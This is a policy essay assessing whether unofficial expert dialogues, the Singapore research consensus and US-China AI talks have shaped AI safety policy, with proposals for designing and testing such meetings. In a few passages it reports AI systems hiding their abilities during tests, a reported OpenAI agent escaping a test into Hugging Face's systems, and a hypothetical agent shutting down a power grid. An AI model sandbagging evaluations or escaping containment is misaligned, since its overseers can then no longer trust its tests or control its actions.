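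*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the institute's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It describes the first dialogue as one of several international influences, along with the Bletchley summit and a one-sentence public warning in May 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. The announcement of the British and American institutes in November 2023 gave the Chinese experts a model. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several of them publicly welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, three months before the scientists discussed such institutes in Venice.

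Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed the association largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. This would explain why the association mainly represents China abroad and, as of June 2025, didn't test AI models as its British and American counterparts do, although some of its member organisations do run such tests. China would probably have created a similar body without the dialogues, though they may have made the association's founders better known and more confident. As far as Singer and colleagues could tell, the association had not yet led to any substantial safety rules for Chinese developers.

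Their study comes closest to an outside assessment of the dialogues, though it is about the association and not the meetings. It isn't entirely detached, because it was published by the Carnegie Endowment, whose president at the time was a signatory of the Venice statement. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the 2015 and 2017 conferences or of what the dialogues changed.

### Agreement on research in Singapore

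Singapore's government has tried to find a subject on which rival companies and countries can agree more easily, and in April 2025 it hosted a conference on which problems in AI safety most need research. *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes the resulting *Singapore Consensus* as the shared priorities of over 100 experts from 11 countries. A second meeting in May 2026 brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries, and Singapore published an updated version of the consensus that July.

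The 2026 contributors include many of the people missing from the dialogues. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft worked on the document with employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff from British, European, Indian, Japanese and South Korean public bodies also contributed, but the list of contributors includes nobody from the US government. Everyone contributed as an individual, so the document doesn't bind their employers.

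Even if it influenced AI companies, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would hardly constrain them. Casper and Mindermann (2026), who led the writing with Oskar Galeev, describe it as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". They argue that agreeing on research, and sharing much of what researchers learn, serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". They compare this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information, since an accident to either company's aircraft makes people afraid of flying.

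That is a sensible way to get competitors to cooperate, but it means their agreement shows very little about what they would give up. A company can support research into AI systems that hide their abilities during tests and still release such a system. Casper and Mindermann themselves write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If so, better research priorities won't fix the most immediate problem.

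The documents could still be useful if they moved money or researchers towards neglected problems. Comparing spending on the listed topics before and after 2025 would help check this, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The clearest result so far is the update. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, named it as a priority for the coming year at an international AI summit in India in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. This shows that the host government took its own document seriously, but it is little evidence of whether others did.

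The Singapore document also isn't independent support for the dialogues' conclusions, because all four founders of the dialogues sit on its steering committee. Other members include Xue and Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute that organized the 2015 and 2017 conferences.

### Promises that cost something

The Venice statement proposed funds for research on safety and verification, but none of its signatories promised any money. The funds would eventually equal a third of all spending on AI research and development. If that spending were $90 billion a year, the funds would need $30 billion, more than 4,000 times what the Future of Life Institute announced in 2015. According to the text that Gardels reproduces, the money should come from governments, philanthropists, companies and experts.

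In 1974, biologists stopped experiments they were already doing. Few AI researchers have had to give up anything comparable. A developer would make a similar sacrifice if it delayed a finished model, paid for outside testing it couldn't control, or let a competitor look for faults in its products. None of these meetings has clearly led a company to do so.

Companies sometimes consider such steps on their own. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. In 2026 they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Competition law can make such deals harder, and each company also risks revealing its product's faults to its main rival. Employees of both companies contributed to the *Singapore Consensus* that year.

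## Unofficial talks on AI between the United States and China

A government could stop its AI companies from racing each other by making them all wait for safety tests, but it might then fear falling behind another country. The United States and China have the most reason to fear this.

American and Chinese experts have been discussing AI and war in private since 2019. In November 2024 their governments agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The experts' meetings may have contributed to these agreements, but the fact that they came first doesn't show that they did.

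### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track II dialogue on AI and international security. The two sides had met 14 times by June 2026, about once every six months, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by the Tsinghua team.

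The participants include scholars and former officials. Ryan Hass and David Edelman, who both worked in the Obama White House, describe the talks from the American side in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded during a United Nations conference. Their Chinese counterpart is Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre. Fu Ying, the centre's founding chair, is a former vice foreign minister who helped build China's AI safety institute.

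The sessions are closed, and neither government has to defend anything the participants say. Edelman considers this a main advantage of Track II, because participants can explore where policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability".

Some of the project's work is about vocabulary, including three reports on AI terms. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes discussing AI safety may mean accidents, while a Chinese listener may expect to hear about spies and armies.

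Members of the Tsinghua team also want the two countries to work through scenarios. Sun Chenghao proposes dividing a nuclear crisis into separate decisions and looking for the risks in each. Such an exercise might begin with an AI system that falsely reports a missile launch. The participants would then ask who checks the report, how many minutes that person has, and what the other country could say in time to prevent a disaster.

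This work affects policy only if officials hear about it. Edelman argues that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies", so they rely on outsiders to suggest directions they might not have thought of. He doesn't claim that an unofficial dialogue has better access than an official one. His account of how the dialogue could help is reasonable, but he is one of its organisers, and in the podcast he doesn't name a government decision it changed.

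*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of US-China dialogues at think tanks and universities. The *Financial Times* reported that employees of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. Scientists from both countries also sign the joint statements on AI "red lines".

A Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023 has a broader agenda. The Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, hosted its third meeting in Beijing in August 2026. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) reports that about 40 people attended, including Chinese officials. The subjects included AI, trade and political trust.

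These channels share some members. Fu, for instance, has also signed some of the scientists' statements. If an idea from these meetings did reach a government, it would be hard to tell which meeting it came from.

### Official talks since 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, since the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve. The two governments did not hold a second round.

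On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met again, in Lima, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump returned to office, he and Xi met in Busan in 2025, and both governments said they would pursue cooperation on AI. But they held no official talks on the subject for more than two years after Geneva (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

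Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They took about four months to begin. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry counts an exchange during that month's trade consultations as the first session of the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

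Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced the dialogue and an incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

The next round was due in November. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight. A week later, the round had not yet happened and the governments had not said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government seems to have announced since then that the round took place.

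Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

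The two governments have described each of their 2026 meetings differently:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks will aim to keep powerful models from non-state groups | There will be a dialogue, with no details of its subject |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" will next meet by November | An "AI Dialogue" will next meet in November |
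| Shenzhen, November | The leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |

After seven years of expert work on terminology, the two governments published different names for the same dialogue (second row), a small setback for the experts who wrote the glossary. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints alongside the American one, is almost identical but says "AI" throughout.

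The difference over Shenzhen matters more. Bessent described a new commitment about military operations, while Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's position that AI should remain under human control, which he had been stating since at least July. Until Beijing confirms the commitment, it is better treated as an American official's account of a conversation than as a joint agreement.

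### Where the nuclear statement came from

The main reason to credit unofficial talks with the 2024 statement is timing. Experts from the two countries had been meeting for five years to discuss AI and international security. They had plenty of time to explain to their governments that a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons would be useful and require them to give up little.

But the American government already held this position. Its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had made similar commitments. In early May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva talks, a State Department arms control official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. The Lima statement therefore matched what Washington had been asking for.

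If the unofficial talks made a difference, they probably did so in Beijing. Chinese participants could have reported that the Americans meant what they said, as Soviet scientists may have done about missile defence in the 1960s. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, knew people who would listen. But Chinese leaders were also hearing from American officials directly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed AI risks with Chinese officials in Beijing in August 2024.

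According to the newsletter, the official talks in Geneva led to the agreement. The timing fits, but if Hass is right about how badly the talks went, they can't have done much more than let the Americans make their request in person. The Lima summit may have mattered more, because it was Biden's last meeting with Xi as president and both governments had reason to want something to announce. A promise about nuclear decisions suited them because it required no inspections and no change to either country's forces.

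The promise also allows extensive use of AI in nuclear command systems. Sun considers a complete ban unrealistic, and the statement doesn't include one. Suppose an AI system displays a 95% likelihood of attack and six minutes left to respond, and the president decides to launch. Because a human made the decision, both countries could build such a system without breaking their promise, even though the president had little chance to question the system's assessment.

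China would probably have agreed to the statement even if the experts had never met. It was a modest change in declared policy, and neither government is known to have been planning to let a computer launch its missiles. The statement was still worth having as a starting point for stricter rules, which is how Sun wants to use it.

### Where the 2026 dialogue came from

Before the Beijing summit, several Chinese experts called for cooperation on AI. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked for official talks to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Three months later, the two presidents agreed to open a dialogue.

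Fu's speech is more likely to have had influence, because she is well connected. But well-connected people also know what their government is considering. Just before the summit, the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, described AI safety as a challenge shared with the United States, so the leadership evidently approved of the subject by then. Fu may have been helping to persuade her government, or preparing foreigners for a decision it was already leaning towards. Articles by Xiao and Sun appeared on 11 and 12 May, a day or two before Trump arrived, almost certainly too late to change the agenda.

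Some of the experts' proposals closely resemble what the governments did next. In May Xiao suggested a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, and on 3 September she proposed emergency contact points between agencies. Bessent proposed his alert system 17 days later. In June the Tsinghua team published Sun's suggestion that the two countries extend their promise of human control over nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. In November Bessent announced that the two countries had agreed on human involvement in all major military operations.

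Coincidence could easily explain such matches. Xiao's September article contains more than a dozen proposals, on subjects from watermarks to child protection. If an expert makes 15 independent proposals and each has a 10% chance of resembling something the governments later do for their own reasons, there is a 79% chance of at least one match. The ideas aren't distinctive either. Moscow and Washington set up a hotline in 1963, and in May Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, also called for crisis communication on AI.

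The incident channel is also hard to attribute to Chinese influence because the American side proposed it. Xiao complained in her article that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda, which left Washington to shape many of the proposals. Her American colleagues at Brookings could have taken her idea to the Treasury, but an official who wanted a result for a summit five days away could also have thought of a hotline without them.

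In EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent says that the talks began at Trump's direction. This is weak evidence, since cabinet members tend to credit the president, but it fits with the leaders announcing the dialogue first and leaving the details to their officials.

Alarm at new AI models is a more convincing explanation for what the governments chose to discuss. Bessent said in May that he wanted to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state groups. An essay that month from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese think tank, cited Mythos, an Anthropic model, as an example of how fast the risks were growing. Later, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Xiao, a Chinese open-source model helped contain it.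 An incident like that gives both governments a reason to want a direct phone line to each other.

The leaders' meeting schedule better explains the timing. Bessent described the planned AI talks as one of the three most important achievements of the Beijing summit. Hass, who helped prepare Xi's visit to the United States under Obama, said in July that the presidents had led people to expect progress before they met again in September. The governments announced the incident channel at the end of the September visit. Sun also noted that Trump wanted to be seen as a peace president.

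China's technical progress may have helped too. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% by October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Rough equality between the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals made negotiation easier during the Cold War, and Washington has more reason to talk to a country whose models are nearly as capable as its own. But a shrinking lead also gives Americans more reason to race, so it can't explain the dialogue by itself.

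With so many other causes, the governments would probably have started a dialogue in 2026 without Brookings or Tsinghua. The unofficial talks may have made this easier by keeping experts in touch while official talks were suspended, but that helps only if officials consult those experts. In 2024, diplomats and White House security staff ran the American side of the talks. In 2026, the governments added AI to their trade consultations, under the US Treasury and China's commerce ministry, where security scholars probably have fewer contacts.

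### Chips, copying and scripts

Some people doubt that the two countries can cooperate on AI while each tries to hold back or outdo the other. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips for training AI, and Bessent kept these controls out of the September talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls. The new limits also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits threatened the improvement in relations.

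The governments also disagree about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a more capable one. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model, Kimi K3, in the summer of 2026, Americans argued over whether Chinese companies had copied leading American models in this way. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards. American models have also drawn suspicion in China. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude.

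These disputes affect the experts as well. Xiao writes that researchers need to be able to meet without worrying that it will damage their companies or make it harder for them to travel. If the people most at risk stay away, the meetings may lack those who know the most about advanced models. A related problem, Xiao writes, is that companies and universities in both countries have much of the expertise, but governments have the authority.

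Another objection is that Chinese participants can only repeat their government's position, as many Soviet delegates had to during the Cold War. The Tsinghua essays do follow official policy closely, praising Beijing's openness and calling on Washington to change its thinking. But Xiao mildly criticizes Beijing for lacking a public agenda, which suggests that she has some freedom. Edelman was also struck to hear people in Beijing admit that AI was moving too fast for their government to keep up. Even participants who only repeat the official position can be useful, since they show what their government is willing to have said abroad.

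A long series of meetings can also become a ritual. The Communist Party's International Department described the Track 1.5 meeting of August 2026 as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The commerce ministry used the same three adjectives for the trade consultations a month later, and such phrases are almost no evidence of whether anyone learned anything.

Hass concedes that some rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue seemed to make no progress, but says that others made sudden advances. He may well be right, since many negotiations go that way. But one could excuse almost any run of failures this way, because the next meeting could always be the productive one. His argument would be more persuasive if the organisers said what the advances were.

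Some American experts have more limited doubts. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thinks arms control is the wrong model for AI at this stage. He argues that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. He would start with standards and guidelines. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, hopes for something between cooperation and unlimited competition. He would begin with technical exchanges on questions such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

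Kyle Chan, of Brookings, said in October that having an official dialogue "matters a lot" because approval from China's leaders lets people there start talking. His view carries some weight because Brookings runs the best-known unofficial dialogue. If Chinese experts need that approval before they can do much, unofficial talks will be most useful when leaders already want them.

### Cooperation without trust

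The organisers reply that the two countries don't need to trust each other. Edelman says the dialogue rests on "mutual interest", and points out that American and Soviet officials also managed to discuss their most dangerous weapons. Neither government wants terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon, or a software fault to start a war.

Mistrust didn't prevent the two governments from talking in 2026, which gives this argument some support. They accused each other of copying, hacking and hegemony all summer, but still agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel in September. Trump and Xi met in November as planned, despite the new limits on chips.

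Shared interest leads to cooperation most easily when the two countries face a common enemy. If American officials learn that a criminal group is using an AI agent to attack Chinese hospitals, they lose little by warning Beijing. Beijing can verify the warning by checking its own hospitals, so it doesn't have to believe that the Americans are friendly.

Reassurance is harder when one government suspects the other. Suppose an AI agent from an American company shuts down part of China's power grid, and Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered it. Washington then uses the new channel to say it was an accident. If Washington would certainly say this after an accident, and would say it 80% of the time after ordering the attack, the message should lower the officials' estimate only to 44%.

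Suppose Washington sends the agent's technical records instead. It could always supply convincing records after a real accident, but could forge them only 10% of the time after an attack. The estimated chance of an attack then falls to 9%. The two countries still don't trust each other, but they have agreed on what counts as good evidence. Experts in unofficial talks could help before a crisis by discussing what such records should contain, without committing anyone to hand them over. The company that owns the agent might object, though, since the records could reveal how its product works.

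Shared interest is weakest as a reason to slow down, because governments, like companies, are tempted to race. No agreement so far requires either government to delay or withhold a model. In the interview where he announced the agreement on military decisions, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

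## How AI safety meetings could be designed and tested

The organisers of an AI meeting can't make companies or governments stop wanting to win. They can choose whom to invite, how often to meet, what to propose and when. Five conditions recur in the cases where experts seem to have had some influence, and each suggests a choice:

| Condition | Case behind it | Choice for an AI meeting |
|---|---|---|
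| Access to decision-makers | Velikhov's place among Gorbachev's advisers | Invite people who can brief a minister, or the executive who approves releases |
| Repeated contact | Neff's 20 trips for the uranium deal | Raise money for several years and keep a core of the same participants |
| A narrow proposal that others can check | The seismic stations in Kazakhstan | Propose one action, with a date and a record that it will leave |
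| A body able to enforce it | The NIH's control of grants after Asilomar | Find out beforehand which agency or law could compel the companies |
| Timing | Soviet doubts about missile defence before 1972 | Keep a finished proposal ready for a summit or an accident |

These conditions are reasonable but unproven, because selection effects influence which cases people remember. Most of them are also harder to meet for AI.

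### Participants who can act

Access to a government was enough for a campaign against missile defence, because governments owned the missiles. AI companies employ many of the people who understand the newest models, and their executives decide when to train and release those models. A safety researcher may know the most about a model's dangers but have no say over its release date. An organiser could therefore ask each invitee whom they will brief afterwards, and when. Founders Pledge similarly advises funders to ask for a plan, such as private briefings or trips to Washington, and not to fund dialogues unconnected to policymaking.

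Delegations also need matching expertise. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) partly blame the failure of the 2024 official talks on the Americans sending technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted to trade. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each country pair senior officials with people who know the technology. The same advice applies to unofficial meetings, where a former ambassador and a machine-learning engineer may find little to discuss.

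Repeated contact can be useful in ways that nobody planned. In 2020 parts of the Chinese military apparently feared an imminent American attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised this fear through unofficial dialogues. The warning reached the Pentagon, and General Mark Milley telephoned his Chinese counterpart to deny that an attack was coming. This account rests on one unnamed source, and American intelligence may have picked up the same fear independently. But the account is plausible, and a channel like this can help in a crisis only if it already exists.

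Organisers told Founders Pledge that the real progress happens in side conversations, often "at the bar", because Chinese participants tend to read out official positions in the formal sessions. Founders Pledge concludes that good hotels and business-class flights may be worth paying for. That may be true, but much of the evidence comes from people who benefit from this spending.

### Proposals that others can check

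AI models are harder to monitor than missile silos, which satellites can photograph. A model is a file that its owner can copy in secret, and nobody can tell what it can do without testing it. The hardware used for training is easier to find, because large data centres need a great deal of electricity and equipment. A promise to limit the computing power used for training is therefore easier to check than a promise not to build a model with a particular ability.

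Companies can also make promises that leave a record, unlike "Developers will put safety first." For example, if each developer promises to give two outside laboratories a new model 30 days before release, the laboratories can report whether the model arrived on time. Their reports would show whether the company had kept its promise, but not whether 30 days was long enough or the tests were any good.

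MacCarthy and Schonander want government specialists from the United States and China to use official talks to exchange methods for testing AI models and preventing misuse. They think the talks should not aim for commitments yet, and that each country should act for its own reasons. They would keep American chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Their precedent is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, in which neither country's restraint depended on the other's.

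This makes sense for threats that both countries want to stop anyway, but it does little about racing. It would also be hard to credit a meeting with a policy that each government had its own reasons to adopt. So an organiser who hopes to slow a race needs a proposal with conditions and checks, even though such a proposal is much less likely to succeed.

### Money and speed

No funder has as much power over the leading AI companies as the NIH had over biologists. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, when the company suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown. A company of that size can ignore a foundation but can't easily ignore a law, so organizers who want enforcement have to interest a legislature or a regulator.

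Organisers of AI safety meetings also have much less time than Pugwash had. Pugwash first met in 1957, 15 years before the treaty limiting missile defences. At that pace, the dialogues that Chinese and Western scientists began in 2023 would produce a treaty in 2038. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles about every four months. If that continues, the tasks will become nearly three times as long between meetings held six months apart.

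A proposal can quickly become outdated, as the events of 2026 show. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. On 9 June it released a version with safeguards, called Fable 5. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both, and by mid-July it had lifted the restriction on Fable 5. A group that met in March to discuss access to such models would have found a different situation at its next meeting.

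Organizers could hold regular meetings so that participants get to know each other, and agree in advance on events that would trigger an extra meeting, such as a serious accident or a model passing a particular test. The group could then meet within two weeks, with a draft proposal already written. During a crisis, officials are more likely to use a two-page proposal than to commission a study.

### The antitrust dispute

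If employees of rival companies agreed at a meeting to delay their models, they might violate the American Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a joint pause in this category. A good motive might not be a defense. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public.

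The law therefore conflicts with two of the design conditions. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, inspection and penalties, would also prove an agreement in court. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until the problem is under control. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but rivals may then keep working. A contract between the companies makes the pause firmer and the legal risk much higher. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between.

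On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in California, arguing that the leaders had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

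The plaintiffs accept that a company is free to slow down by itself. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone. Public support for a rival's essay seems weak evidence of an agreement, particularly if nobody named a date or a limit. But the suit could discourage meetings even if it fails, because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, defending a case can take years, and AI safety meetings usually produce joint statements.

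In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that his company didn't need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The law had evidently not stopped rivals from talking about safety, though that carries less legal risk than agreeing to delay a product.

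People in this dispute often argue about different requests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, while Amodei's phrase covers only conversations. A waiver for conversations would let competitors compare test results, but they would need much wider permission to withhold products together.

Opponents suspect the companies of wanting protection from competition. Giving his personal opinion, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulations could keep new rivals out (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request a "ruse".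 Some members of Congress were more sympathetic. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

The suspicion is reasonable, since a pause could preserve the lead of whichever companies were ahead when it began. This objection is stronger against a private agreement that the leading companies write themselves than against a public rule that applies mainly to them.

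Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw some value in official guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The letter would reassure companies about the Justice Department but would not prevent private subscribers or a state attorney general from suing. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

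Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when a model reaches a set level of danger. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying it, and it would also provide the missing enforcement. But Felstead thinks such a law is unlikely soon, and President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

Until the law is clearer, organisers can limit discussions with company employees to subjects such as test methods, accidents and draft legislation, and exclude prices, product plans and release dates. They can also have a competition lawyer attend, and send proposals to lawmakers instead of asking the companies to adopt them together. Even the plaintiffs in the September suit say they don't object to companies asking Congress for rules.

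### What ten sessions might be worth

Founders Pledge estimates that one session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, including about a week of hotel and conference rooms and the briefings before and after. Ten sessions at $200,000 each would cost $2 million. If the sessions raised the chance of an agreement by one percentage point, the cost per expected agreement would be $2 million ÷ 0.01, or $200 million. If they raised it by ten points, it would be $20 million.

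| Cost of ten sessions | Chance rises by 0.1 point | By 1 point | By 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| $2 million | $2 billion | $200 million | $20 million |
| $3 million | $3 billion | $300 million | $30 million |

The answer varies threefold down each column and a hundredfold across each row. An organiser can find the right row by asking hotels for their prices, but nobody knows which column is right. The true figure could be negative if the meetings do harm.

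Participants' time is a further cost. If 30 people give five days to each session and a day of each person's time is worth $2,000, ten sessions use $3 million of their time. This raises the total to $5 million, and the cost assuming a one-point effect to $500 million. The increase is large, but the uncertainty about the effect matters much more.

A funder can also calculate how much the meetings would have to raise the probability of an agreement to justify their cost. To cover the original $2 million, they would have to raise it by 0.2 percentage points if an agreement is worth $1 billion, or by four points if it is worth $50 million.

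Nobody can measure effects this small by counting agreements. Suppose agreements follow in 5% of comparable situations without meetings and 6% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 8,000 situations of each kind. Detecting an increase from 5% to 15% would still take about 140 of each. Evaluators therefore have to study the earlier steps, such as whether participants change their minds and whether officials hear about it.

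Evaluating those steps can be worth more than holding another session. Suppose a funder can support one of two ten-session series, each costing $2 million. One would add ten points and the other only one, but the funder doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random adds 5.5 points on average. If a $200,000 evaluation of pilot sessions raises the chance of choosing the better series from 50% to 70%, the average rises by 1.8 points, to 7.3. Spending the same money on an eleventh session would add about 0.55.

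### How to test a meeting

Before the first session, organisers should write down which decision they hope to change, who will make it and by when, and how likely they think the change is with and without the meeting. Forecasters with no stake in the project should do the same, and someone outside the project should keep a copy. This prevents organisers from searching through a dozen proposals years later for one that resembles a new policy. The forecasts also build up a record that can be checked for accuracy. If organisers give each of 20 independent outcomes a 40% chance and only two happen, they were almost certainly too optimistic.

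Participants should record their views before the meeting, just after it and again six months later, when some of the enthusiasm may have worn off. Organisers should ask them to estimate the chance that a rival would honour a promise to delay a release, and to say whether they would advise their own employer or government to accept such a promise. These questions are more informative than asking whether the meeting was useful, which will mostly produce polite answers.

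When organisers have more suitable candidates than places, they can create a comparison group by choosing whom to invite at random, then surveying both the invited and the uninvited candidates. But random selection makes it hard to bring the same people together repeatedly, and organisers would not leave the attendance of someone like a president's adviser to chance. As a compromise, they can invite the core group directly and draw lots for the remaining places.

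Organisers of a 30-place meeting could fill ten of the places by lot from 20 equally suitable candidates. After ten meetings with new candidates each time, they could compare 100 people they invited with 100 they did not. If 20% of the uninvited people brief an official within six months, this comparison would probably detect a rise to 40% among those invited, but would usually miss a rise to 25%. Organisers should count invited people who declined, because dropping them would leave a keener group to compare with the uninvited. The result would apply only to the people in the lottery, who probably have less influence than those given the other 20 places.

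A log of the ideas participants pass on would supply the evidence that historians of Pugwash often lack. Each entry would summarise the idea in one sentence and record who passed it to whom, when and in what form, and what the recipient did next. Participants should also record when they briefed nobody. A proposal containing an unusual number or phrase would be easier to recognise in an official document.

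Such a log could endanger people who spoke freely, especially in China. Replacing each participant's name with a code would help protect them, though perhaps not against a determined intelligence service. An American court could also order organisers to hand over the log, so it should contain no commercial information, which participants shouldn't discuss at the meeting anyway.

Finally, outsiders should interview the officials who were supposed to receive the ideas. They should ask where an official first heard of a proposal before mentioning the meeting, since people tend to agree that a meeting mattered once someone suggests it. They should also interview officials whom nobody briefed. If both groups of officials had the same idea at the same time, it probably didn't come from the meeting. The funder should pay the interviewers the same whatever they find and let them publish the results.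 Chinese officials may refuse to talk, in which case the interviewers will learn much more about one government than the other.

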